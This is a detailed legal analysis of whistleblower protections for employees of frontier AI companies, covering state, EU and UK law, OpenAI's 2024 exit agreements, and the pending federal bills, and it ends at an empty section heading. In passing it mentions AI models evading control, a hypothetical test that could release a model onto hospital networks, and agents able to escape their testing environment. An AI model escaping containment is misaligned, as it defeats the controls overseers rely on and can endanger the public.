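Illinois copied much of California's SB 53 in an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act's anonymous internal reporting channel goes beyond California's approach, but SB 53 requires the same channel.

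The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* is weaker than the law it copies. It has no contributing-factor rule, no provision for lawyers' fees and no temporary orders, and under another section, the act creates no private right to sue. An Illinois employee would do better to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The new law also amends that act to cover reports of violations of the new law, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

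The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), whose whistleblower section took effect on October 1, 2026, is weaker still. Its definition of catastrophic risk omits a model's evasion of control, and it caps the penalty at $1,000 per violation. It also bans company rules, policies and contracts that provide for retaliation, but doesn't directly ban retaliation itself. Hardly any company would write such a policy, and a company that retaliated on a pretext could say that its policies forbid retaliation. An employee might still have a claim under Connecticut's general whistleblower law, but that law mostly concerns legal violations.

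### The European Union and Britain

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive's rule on proof favors employees more than California's does. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. She doesn't have to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

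The directive also covers contractors, board members, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, which could include an evaluator's staff. It protects some public disclosures, for example when someone reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

The EU Whistleblower Directive still requires a breach of law, but the AI Act makes more dangers count as breaches. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee in Dublin could report a failure to do so, while a colleague in California might find that the same danger breaks no law. Each country implements the directive through its own legislation, so the details vary.

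Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened a channel for whistleblowers. This would be risky for someone employed in San Francisco. The AI Office could act on her information, but she probably couldn't challenge a dismissal in a European court. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities, not foreign ones, and it is unclear whether section 1102.5 covers reports to a foreign agency.

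The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where several leading AI companies have offices. Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't help London staff either, because US courts have generally refused to apply its whistleblower section abroad. These employees rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996. Even if no law has been broken, the Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered" and that reporting it is in the public interest.

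The word "likely" could weaken protection for people who warn about improbable disasters. In *Kraus v. Penna*, an appeal tribunal interpreted the same word, in a neighboring clause about legal obligations, to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent could argue that such a risk already endangers people, just as a worn tire endangers a driver before it bursts.

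British law protects workers who report to their employer. It also protects reports to listed regulators and members of Parliament, under somewhat stricter conditions. A report to anyone else must meet further tests, including that it was reasonable in the circumstances. Causation is harder to prove than in California, because a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the report was the main reason for it.

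### Three cases

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tells her manager that a planned hacking test could release a model onto hospital networks. The test breaks no law and complies with the company's framework. SB 53 protects her if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes that more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury in one incident. If she expects five deaths, or her job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents, no California statute clearly protects her, though section 740 probably would if she worked in New York.

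If she takes the same warning to an outside evaluator such as METR, neither SB 53 nor section 740 protects that conversation. The company wouldn't need a pretext, since it could openly say it dismissed her for talking to METR. If she had told her manager first, that report would still be protected, and she could argue that it was the real reason for her dismissal. But the conversation with METR would give the company a strong same-action defense.

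Finally, a self-employed contractor who tests models might write to California's attorney general that the company skipped a test its framework required. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who did this, but it protects the contractor only if a court decides that she is legally an employee. She is better protected if the company sues her for disclosing trade secrets, because the federal immunity for such disclosures covers contractors too.

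The table applies each law to someone who works where that law is in force. In the last column, the New York contractor writes to the state attorney general, the EU contractor to the AI Office, and the British contractor to a member of Parliament.

| Law | Researcher warns her manager of a lawful danger | Researcher tells an outside evaluator | Contractor reports a violation to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
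| California, section 1102.5 | Does not protect | Does not protect | Unclear; depends on whether she is legally an employee |
| SB 53's whistleblower section | Protects covered employees if the danger is large enough | Does not protect | Unclear; she must also have a covered role |
| California's public policy exception | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; depends on whether she is legally an employee |
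| New York, section 740 | Protects | Does not protect | Protects, usually only if she tried to tell the company first |
| National Labor Relations Act | Does not protect | Does not protect | Does not protect |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Does not protect, unless the company misled investors | Does not protect | Does not protect a report to a state official |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Unclear; "lawful" in California may be a breach there | Unclear; probably only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | Protects |
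| UK Employment Rights Act | Probably protects | Unclear; depends on whether it was reasonable | Unclear; covers some contractors |

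## Equity, contracts, visas and delay: where remedies fall short

An AI researcher who proves retaliation can win her job back, along with lost pay, damages and legal fees. But the ruling may come years after her dismissal. By then, the models she worked on are obsolete and she has lost her unvested shares. If she was on a work visa, she may also have had to leave the country.

### What a winning employee gets

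Sarbanes-Oxley entitles an employee who wins her case to whatever relief makes her whole, including reinstatement, back pay with interest, compensation for harms such as distress, and lawyers' fees. Back pay is what she would have earned at the company minus what she earned elsewhere in the meantime, and Dodd-Frank doubles it.

Reinstatement is worth less to an AI researcher than to most employees. A forklift driver can return after three years to much the same job, but a researcher will find a different generation of models, and her old team may be gone. The company can also restore her title without giving her important work. If the two sides can no longer work together, courts often award front pay instead, based on an estimate of her future losses.

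A researcher whom all the frontier companies distrust can't easily find similar work, and no award can restore the years of access she lost. If she is still well regarded, she might have a better-paid job within a month. Her back pay would then be close to zero, and a company that fired her to silence her would pay little for it.

### Unvested shares

AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, meaning employees earn more of them the longer they stay at the company. A dismissed employee normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

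Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses a researcher who earns a salary of $400,000 a year and holds $6 million in unvested shares that would have vested over the next three years. She wins her case three years later, having found no other work, and the share price hasn't changed. She has lost $1.2 million in salary and $6 million in shares, a total of $7.2 million. The table ignores interest and other damages.

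| Award | Amount | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay on salary | $1.2 million | 17% |
| Double back pay on salary | $2.4 million | 33% |
| Back pay on salary, plus the shares | $7.2 million | 100% |
| Double back pay on salary and shares | $14.4 million | 200% |

For her, counting the shares matters far more than doubling the salary, but that isn't true of everyone. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Twice such an engineer's salary is 86 to 112 percent of total pay, so double back pay would roughly cover the loss. It falls furthest short for senior staff with large grants, and for anyone whose shares have risen a lot since the company granted them.

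Courts have not settled whether an employee can recover unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as thin and contested. Judges have sometimes awarded lost stock options as damages, but they have also called such losses speculative. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age discrimination case, the Tenth Circuit upheld an award for an executive's lost gains on his options. A California appeals court later held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not "wages". That ruling concerned the state's wage laws, so it doesn't decide what counts as back pay under a whistleblower statute, but a company would cite it.

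A researcher suing under Sarbanes-Oxley has a good argument that only the shares would make her whole. The company's best reply is that she might have left before they vested. Suppose a third of the shares would have vested at the end of each year, and the court assumes a 20 percent chance each year that she would have left anyway. Adjusting for that chance would reduce the award from $6 million to about $3.9 million.

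The valuation date can matter even more. If the share price triples between her dismissal and the ruling, an award based on the price at dismissal gives her $6 million for shares now worth $18 million. Ordering the company to hand over the shares would avoid this shortfall, though she would also bear any fall in the price.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vested shares are normally safe when someone leaves. At OpenAI they were not, as Vox reported in May 2024. An exit letter from OpenAI (2024) to an employee who had resigned gave that person 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose all vested units. By signing, the employee agreed to:

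- make no disparaging statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date
- keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family
- give up claims against the company, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation
- return the units and pay OpenAI's legal costs if the company proved a breach

Because of the last term, someone who signed and then criticized the company five years later could still have lost their units.

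Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that about $2 million in equity was at stake. In an online forum, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. On those figures, the family would have had at most about $350,000 without it. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI, although he did not yet know what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

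After Vox's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. But Gizmodo noted that Altman had reportedly signed some of the documents containing such provisions. His signature shows only that he could have known about them, since executives often sign documents without reading them closely.

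On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also apologized, dropped the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers and released former employees from them unless the promise was mutual. So Kokotajlo seems to have kept the equity he had expected to lose.

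A threat to take vested equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI told CNBC, in a statement that Quartz quotes, that it never took anyone's vested equity, and that may well be true. But it could also put pressure on people by restricting share sales. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it, and OpenAI told one person who refused to sign that it could keep him from selling, according to the Vox reporting that Pixel Envy discusses.

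### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no interference with vested pay because of such criticism
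- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- a culture in which employees can raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The first principle would be easy for a company to accept, but the fourth is much harder because employees and managers will often disagree about whether the other channels have failed. All four signers who worked at OpenAI at the time stayed anonymous, less than two weeks after the company apologized for its exit agreements.

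That summer, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. Their law firm's press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024), alleges that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower awards, and that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for the SEC. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell past and current employees about their rights.

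The 2024 release supports these allegations only in part. One paragraph required written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer before the employee disclosed any confidential information, but another allowed the employee to give information to any state or federal agency. An employee reading both without a lawyer might reasonably have been unsure which applied. The release also waived any money the employee might receive from a claim an agency pursued on the employee's behalf, which comes close to waiving an SEC award. Other versions of the agreement may have been stricter.

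In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for its revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had let them (Grassley, 2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011. Under the rule, "no person may take any action to impede" someone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against them. The SEC has used the rule against both private and public companies, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), so OpenAI's private status would not have protected it.

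The SEC can penalize a company for a severance clause without proving that the clause silenced anyone. In *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), Foot Locker had paid severance to about 148 departing employees who signed away their right to SEC awards but remained free to report violations. The SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent and of no attempt to enforce the clause, and Foot Locker had begun removing it before the SEC made contact. The company still paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement.

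The investment firm Two Sigma used a clause that made departing staff state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, according to the National Law Review. Someone who had complained to the SEC could either lie or refuse to sign, which would identify her as a complainant and lose her the exit payment. Penalties vary widely. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid $18 million over confidentiality terms in its settlements with clients.

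The rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, so a company can comply by adding an exception for the SEC while forbidding a former employee to tell anyone else that its models are dangerous. California law goes a little further. Since 2022, it has required separation agreements to leave people free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, but this requirement doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

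Enforcement also depends on the SEC's priorities. The agency brought nearly two dozen cases between 2015 and October 2023, including five in the last fiscal year of that period, according to Regulatory & Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023). The Foot Locker settlement was the first since January 2025, Debevoise notes.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI (2026) says it protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy. Its revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published in January, lists retaliation as misconduct and gives AI safety concerns their own category. The 2024 version's example of a safety concern was a violation of a law, regulation or company policy, which would have left out most of the dangers under debate.

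AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leadership criticisms of the old policy, so it was partly judging how well the company had followed its advice. Other companies have published less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said their policies existed but were not public. The Information reports that Anthropic has since taken steps similar to OpenAI's, and that one unnamed company answered AIWI's request to publish its policy with a cease-and-desist letter.

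A promise not to retaliate doesn't help much when the employer gives a pretext. OpenAI's policy against retaliation was in force when it dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and OpenAI says it complied because the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. A company that investigates itself and judges its own motives will rarely find that it broke such a promise.

### Private arbitration and legal costs

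OpenAI's 2024 release required disputes to go to private arbitration in San Francisco. In arbitration, the parties pay a private judge to decide the case in a closed hearing without a jury, and courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds. Sarbanes-Oxley voids agreements to arbitrate future claims under that law. Claims under Dodd-Frank and California's section 1102.5 have no such protection, so an arbitration agreement that a researcher signed on her first day may keep those claims out of court.

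Secrecy is a particular problem in pretext cases because an employee may never learn that the company has already lost arbitrations over similar dismissals. Employees also seem to do worse in arbitration. Alexander Colvin, who studies employment relations, found in 2011 that they won about 21 percent of the cases that arbitrators decided, well below their success rates in court. Part of that gap is probably because stronger or more valuable cases go to court. Arbitration is also usually faster, which helps someone whose savings are shrinking and whose skills are going out of date.

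Taking a retaliation case to trial can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Employees who win can usually recover their lawyers' fees, but until then they have to pay a lawyer themselves or find one who will work for a share of the award. Lawyers are more likely to accept a share if the award includes unvested stock. A lawyer who takes 40 percent would earn $480,000 from the researcher's back pay on salary alone, and $2.9 million if the award included her shares. If the case needs $600,000 of work and has an even chance of success, the lawyer would probably accept it if the shares counted and refuse it if they didn't, unless fees from the company made up the difference. AIWI offers grants to help AI whistleblowers with their defense, and puts them in touch with lawyers who sometimes work for free.

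The 2024 release made this worse for anyone who signed it. Each side had to pay half the cost of the arbitration, and the loser had to pay the winner's legal fees except where the law forbade it. California courts generally don't let employers impose such costs on employees who bring claims under the state's worker protection laws, but a former employee would first have had to challenge those terms.

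### Work visas

Many researchers at frontier companies hold visas that depend on their employer, most often the H-1B for skilled workers. After a dismissal, an H-1B worker generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another status or leave the country. The same limit applies to O-1 visas, for people of extraordinary ability, and to L-1 visas, for staff who transfer within a company.

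Even if OSHA met its 60-day target for an investigation, the ruling would arrive at about the time a fired visa holder had to leave the country. If she won after leaving, she would need a new visa to return. Gitau and colleagues add that losing a job can wipe out years of progress toward permanent residency.

Immigration officials can excuse a lapse in status when an H-1B employer retaliated against a worker for reporting violations of the visa program's labor rules. A researcher who reported a dangerous model can't use that exception. If she is well known, a competitor may sponsor her within days. A junior engineer is under more pressure, as is someone who has just lost her job over an alleged leak and has to explain it to every prospective sponsor.

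### Relief before the final ruling

Because much of the harm happens in the first months, an order that keeps the employee in her job or on the payroll can help her more than a larger award later. The table compares the main kinds of such orders.

| Early remedy | What the employee must show | When | What she can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US injunction | She is likely to win, and money can't repair the harm | After she sues | Reinstatement or another order |
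| California injunction | Reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated | After she sues | Any appropriate order |
| OSHA preliminary reinstatement | Reasonable cause, after an investigation | Often many months later | Her job, or sometimes only her pay |
| Temporary reinstatement of miners | The complaint is not frivolous | Soon after she complains | Her job, or sometimes only her pay |
| UK interim relief | A "pretty good chance" of winning | She must apply within seven days | Her job, or her pay until the case ends |

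Ordinary injunctions seldom help because they require irreparable harm. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that lost income and a damaged reputation don't normally qualify, because money can make up for them later. A researcher could argue that money can't replace her access to models or her right to stay in the country. The reasonable-cause test in California's SB 53 is easier to meet. It also applies to claims under section 1102.5, and the state's Labor Commissioner can also ask a court for such an injunction.

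OSHA rarely orders a company to reinstate an employee because it must first find in her favor, and even if OSHA issues an order, the company may not comply. In 2006 the Second Circuit declined to enforce one such order in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies*, and each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Congress has done better in federal mine safety law, which gives a miner his job back while his case continues unless his complaint is frivolous.

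In Britain, an employee who says her employer dismissed her for whistleblowing can apply for interim relief within seven days of her last day at work. A tribunal then holds a short hearing, usually without witnesses, and decides whether she is likely to win her case. Appeal judges have interpreted "likely" to mean a good deal more than a 51 percent chance. If she succeeds at this hearing and the company won't take her back, the tribunal orders it to keep paying her until the case ends. She keeps the money even if she later loses the case.

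The tribunals do not appear to publish how often they grant interim relief, but employment lawyers regard it as rare. An employee with an incriminating email is more likely to pass the test than one facing a plausible pretext, because a judge who can't question witnesses will struggle to say that a detailed misconduct letter is probably false. Seven days is also little time to find a lawyer and collect documents after losing access to a work account. Contractors and other workers who aren't employees can't apply.

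The British remedy has an advantage over reinstatement for AI companies, because a company that suspects a researcher of leaking can keep her away from its models while it pays her. If she earns $400,000 a year and the final ruling takes 18 months, that costs $600,000, which the company can't recover even if it was right about the leak. The order also preserves "any other benefit derived from the employment", so she could argue that her shares should keep vesting. If a tribunal agreed, six months into the case she might have more at stake in the order than in the final award.

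## The federal AI whistleblower bills and what they would miss

In May 2025 U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which would protect AI employees who report a serious danger even if it breaks no law. The bill would apply in every state and to every job, so it would cover many people whom California's SB 53 leaves out. But it relies on the same slow Labor Department process as Sarbanes-Oxley, and two apparent drafting errors could cause employees to lose cases they ought to win.

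### What an employee could report

S. 1792 protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for their work, regardless of the employer's size. The employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass them, or discriminate in the terms of their "employment or post-employment". The term "post-employment" would probably cover an AI company's threat to cancel a former employee's vested shares.

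The bill covers two kinds of reports. The first is about an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. For example, an engineer could report that a supplier's staff can copy a model's weights. The definition fits less well when a model escapes on its own, because nobody has acquired it. If someone at OpenAI had warned before July 2026 that the company's agents could escape their testing environment, the warning would probably have had to qualify as the second kind of report.

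That second kind concerns an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee only has to reasonably believe that one of these has happened.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the danger test the bill's defining feature. The paper points out that the law protecting federal employees has used the same test for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. A danger to five people could qualify, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50.

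The test is still harder for AI researchers to meet because courts also ask how likely the harm is and how soon it might come. The Federal Circuit did so in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, which concerned a police chief who had warned that too few officers were patrolling parks and roads around Washington. It said the law should not protect a warning about harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions. A company could use that against a researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 2 percent. She would do better to describe a particular failure, such as a test network with a working connection to the internet, than a general fear about where AI is heading.

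An employee could report to a regulator or law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. The clause on agencies omits the word "federal", so a letter to California's attorney general probably counts. Inside the company, she could tell her supervisor or anyone working for the company who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate. Journalists and the public are not on the list.

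### The company's response

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could then cite even a superficial response as a defense.

They overstate the burden somewhat, since a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate would be enough. The more serious problem is that the bill may not protect a first warning. If a researcher tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no inadequate response for her to report. If the company fires her the next day, it could argue that she warned it too early to be protected. A court might avoid this result by treating the company's existing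 plans as its response, but it would be simpler for the bill to protect reports of the danger itself.

The bill also wouldn't cover a violation of state AI law that broke no federal law and left no serious danger unaddressed. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws. Luskin goes further in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, proposing to cover companies' failures to follow their own safety rules. She gives the example of OpenAI's reportedly rushed tests of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024. Her proposal might tempt companies to write vaguer rules, but the temptation would be small. The bill would not fine a company for breaking its rules, only stop it from punishing the person who pointed out the breach.

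### Two apparent drafting errors

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. She could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Otherwise the bill uses the complaint procedures of AIR21, the aviation statute.

Those procedures include AIR21's 90-day deadline for filing a complaint. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedures but sets its own deadline of 180 days, while S. 1792 sets no complaint deadline of its own. Gitau and colleagues list the bill's time limit as six years from the retaliation, or three from the day the employee discovers the relevant facts. But those limits apply only to lawsuits, and she can't sue without first complaining to the Labor Department. If she lost her job on March 1, she would apparently have until May 30 to complain. If she read about the six years and waited until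 July, she would probably lose the right both to complain and to sue. Sarbanes-Oxley originally had a 90-day deadline too, and many early claims failed because of it before Congress doubled it.

The second apparent error is that S. 1792 applies AIR21's contributing-factor rule to complaints before the Labor Department but doesn't mention the burden of proof in court. Sarbanes-Oxley has a sentence applying the same rule in both places. A company could argue that Congress left that sentence out on purpose, so that an employee in court must prove but-for cause, as the Supreme Court required for Title VII in *Nassar*. A judge might well reject the argument, since the lawsuit continues a complaint that began under the easier rule. If the judge accepted it, though, the researcher in the earlier example, whose employer had a 60 percent chance of dismissing her anyway, would win before the department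 and lose in court. Congress could fix both errors by copying two short provisions from Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Remedies and waivers

An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. The Labor Department or a court could also order "any other appropriate remedy".

An employee could not sign these rights away, and an agreement to arbitrate could not keep her from using them. OpenAI's 2024 exit release would therefore not have blocked a claim under this law, but many employees would not know that. Gitau and colleagues note that a broad confidentiality agreement can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. They propose a ban on impeding reports, modeled on SEC Rule 21F-17. The ban seems well worth adding, because *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office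 of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives the chilling effect of such agreements as a main reason for the bill.

### Where the bills stand

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. A year later it had received no further action, according to Bill Sponsor's *A bill to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers reporting AI security*. The bill doesn't appear to have advanced since, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the congressional term ends in early January 2027.

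The delay doesn't seem to reflect a partisan split. Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the bill, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version. Whistleblower groups and AI policy organizations endorsed the legislation, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office later listed many more supporters, including the National Employment Law Project.

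In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to attach the proposal to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment was one of more than 200 that senators submitted on the same day, and it was left on the table, available but not yet under debate (Congressional Record, 2026). There is no sign that the Senate had adopted it by early December. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792 and say it improves on the bill by covering contractors. But S. 1792 already covers contractors, so the amendment doesn't seem to close any important gap.

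Broader AI legislation has also stalled. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, but Cruz said in September that they had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee session on another proposal, the FRONTIER Act. After the Hugging Face breach, he wanted the bill to include language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). None of these proposals appears to have become law.

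### The Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the Labor Department procedure, the double back pay and both apparent drafting errors. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and it drops security vulnerabilities. Obernolte had sponsored the House version of S. 1792 a year earlier, so he presumably knew what the draft left out.

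Part of the danger test may still apply through a cross-reference. The draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. Those paragraphs cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, regardless of the employer's response. They also cover refusing an order that would break the law and helping a colleague exercise her rights, two protections that Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to include.

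If the cross-reference applies to private employees, the House draft is in some ways broader than the Senate bill. A company would argue that the two paragraphs protect only federal employees, so a private employee can't make a disclosure "under" them. But on that reading, the phrase would have almost no effect in a section about private employers, and courts usually try to avoid such results. Congress should write the danger test into the draft so that employees don't have to risk their jobs on how a court reads the cross-reference.

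The draft would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. General laws, such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740, would remain in force. The draft would probably block SB 53's safety duties where they concern a model's development before release. It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive, because it regulates employment but applies only to frontier developers. In the worst case for employees, Californians who report a danger that breaks no law would lose their state protection, and the federal protection would cover only reports of violations. The ban on state laws would last three years unless Congress renewed it, while the draft's own whistleblower section has no end date.

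The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would override some state laws too, and that the company planned to rewrite that wording after safety advocates objected.

The House draft does more than S. 1792 to provide someone who can judge a technical warning. It would require the largest developers to hire outside auditors, licensed by a center in the Commerce Department, to review their safety practices twice a year. The auditors could demand records and access to staff, but the draft doesn't list them among the people employees can safely report to. An employee could argue that an auditor hired by the company counts as someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. The company would dispute this, so staff might hesitate to answer the auditors' questions frankly.

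The table compares the two texts on the points that critics raise most often.

| Issue | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Protects reports if the company failed to respond appropriately | Unclear |
| Refusal of an unlawful order | Not clearly protected | Possibly protected |
| Contractors | Protected | Protected |
| Outside evaluators' staff | Not protected from the AI company | Not protected from the AI company |
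| Reports to outside evaluators | Generally not protected | Possibly protected if the evaluator is a hired auditor |
| Unvested shares | Unclear | Unclear |
| Immigration status | No specific protection | No specific protection |
| Presumption for early dismissals | None | None |
| Awards | None | None |

### How much the missing protections matter

How the bills treat shares matters most for senior researchers. Both texts double the back pay "otherwise owed" to the employee, and a company could argue that it never owed her shares that had not vested. In the earlier example, double back pay on salary alone covered only a third of her loss. A court could award the shares as another appropriate remedy, but if the law explicitly mentioned equity, as Gitau and colleagues propose, she would not have to rely on the court choosing to do so.

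The visa proposal is more ambitious. An employee who credibly showed that retaliation had put her immigration status at risk would get permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. This would solve a problem that money cannot, because the help would arrive before she had to leave the country. It would also give someone who expects to lose her job for ordinary reasons a stronger motive to file a complaint. Officials would have to review documents showing what the employee reported and what the company did next, which should exclude the weakest claims but not every doubtful one.

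A 90-day presumption of retaliation like California's would probably add less, since timing is already strong evidence under the contributing-factor rule. It would matter more if courts required but-for cause, though fixing that drafting error directly would be better.

Outside evaluators are a larger omission. A METR researcher doesn't work for the company whose model she tests, so neither text would stop the company from ending her access after she reported it to Congress. Both would protect her if METR dismissed her to keep the company happy. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to people whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Such a rule would need careful drafting, because companies must be free to end an evaluation for ordinary reasons, and some might respond to the rule by granting less access.

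Gitau and colleagues also propose fines for retaliation of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $200 million, enough to get managers' attention. They would add prison terms for individuals who knowingly retaliate, but these would rarely apply to pretextual retaliation, because prosecutors would have to prove the manager's motive beyond a reasonable doubt. Most employees struggle to prove it even by a preponderance of the evidence.

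Neither text offers awards for tips. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI. She notes that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70 percent, of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. This is good evidence that insiders can help the government, but those cases, unlike most safety warnings, produced money that the government could share with them.

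### Gaps that the outcomes suggest

Critics have said less about how companies explain dismissals. Neither bill requires the employer to give written reasons at the time. Someone in Korbak's position might wait months to see a detailed list of their alleged violations, which could first appear in the company's reply to the Labor Department.

Neither bill directly addresses selective leak inquiries. A search aimed only at critics might count as harassment, but the bills don't require a company to show that it also searched others. They also protect only a "lawful act" of providing information, and don't specify when an employee may copy documents to support her report. A company that fired her for copying files would argue that the copying was unlawful, and the courts would have to revisit the arguments over *Vannoy* and *Erhart*.

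S. 1792 would protect an employee's job when she reports a danger that breaks no law, but it would not extend the federal trade secret immunity to that report. She could still have to defend a trade secret lawsuit over the report even if she won her retaliation case.

The only early relief in the bills is preliminary reinstatement by the Labor Department, which has to wait for the department's slow investigation. Gitau and colleagues propose letting officials ask a court for a temporary order, as California does. That would help more if the employee could also ask the court herself, since an agency that takes nine months to investigate may take months to decide whether to go to court.

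S. 1792 also weakens a useful AIR21 rule, under which the FAA receives a copy of each complaint. The bill instead requires the department to notify only the people named in the complaint, including the employer. If an engineer complained that her company fired her for reporting a dangerous model, the department would have to notify the company but not any agency that could examine the model. The House draft has the same wording, although it also creates a technical center that could receive such notices.

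### The three cases under the bills

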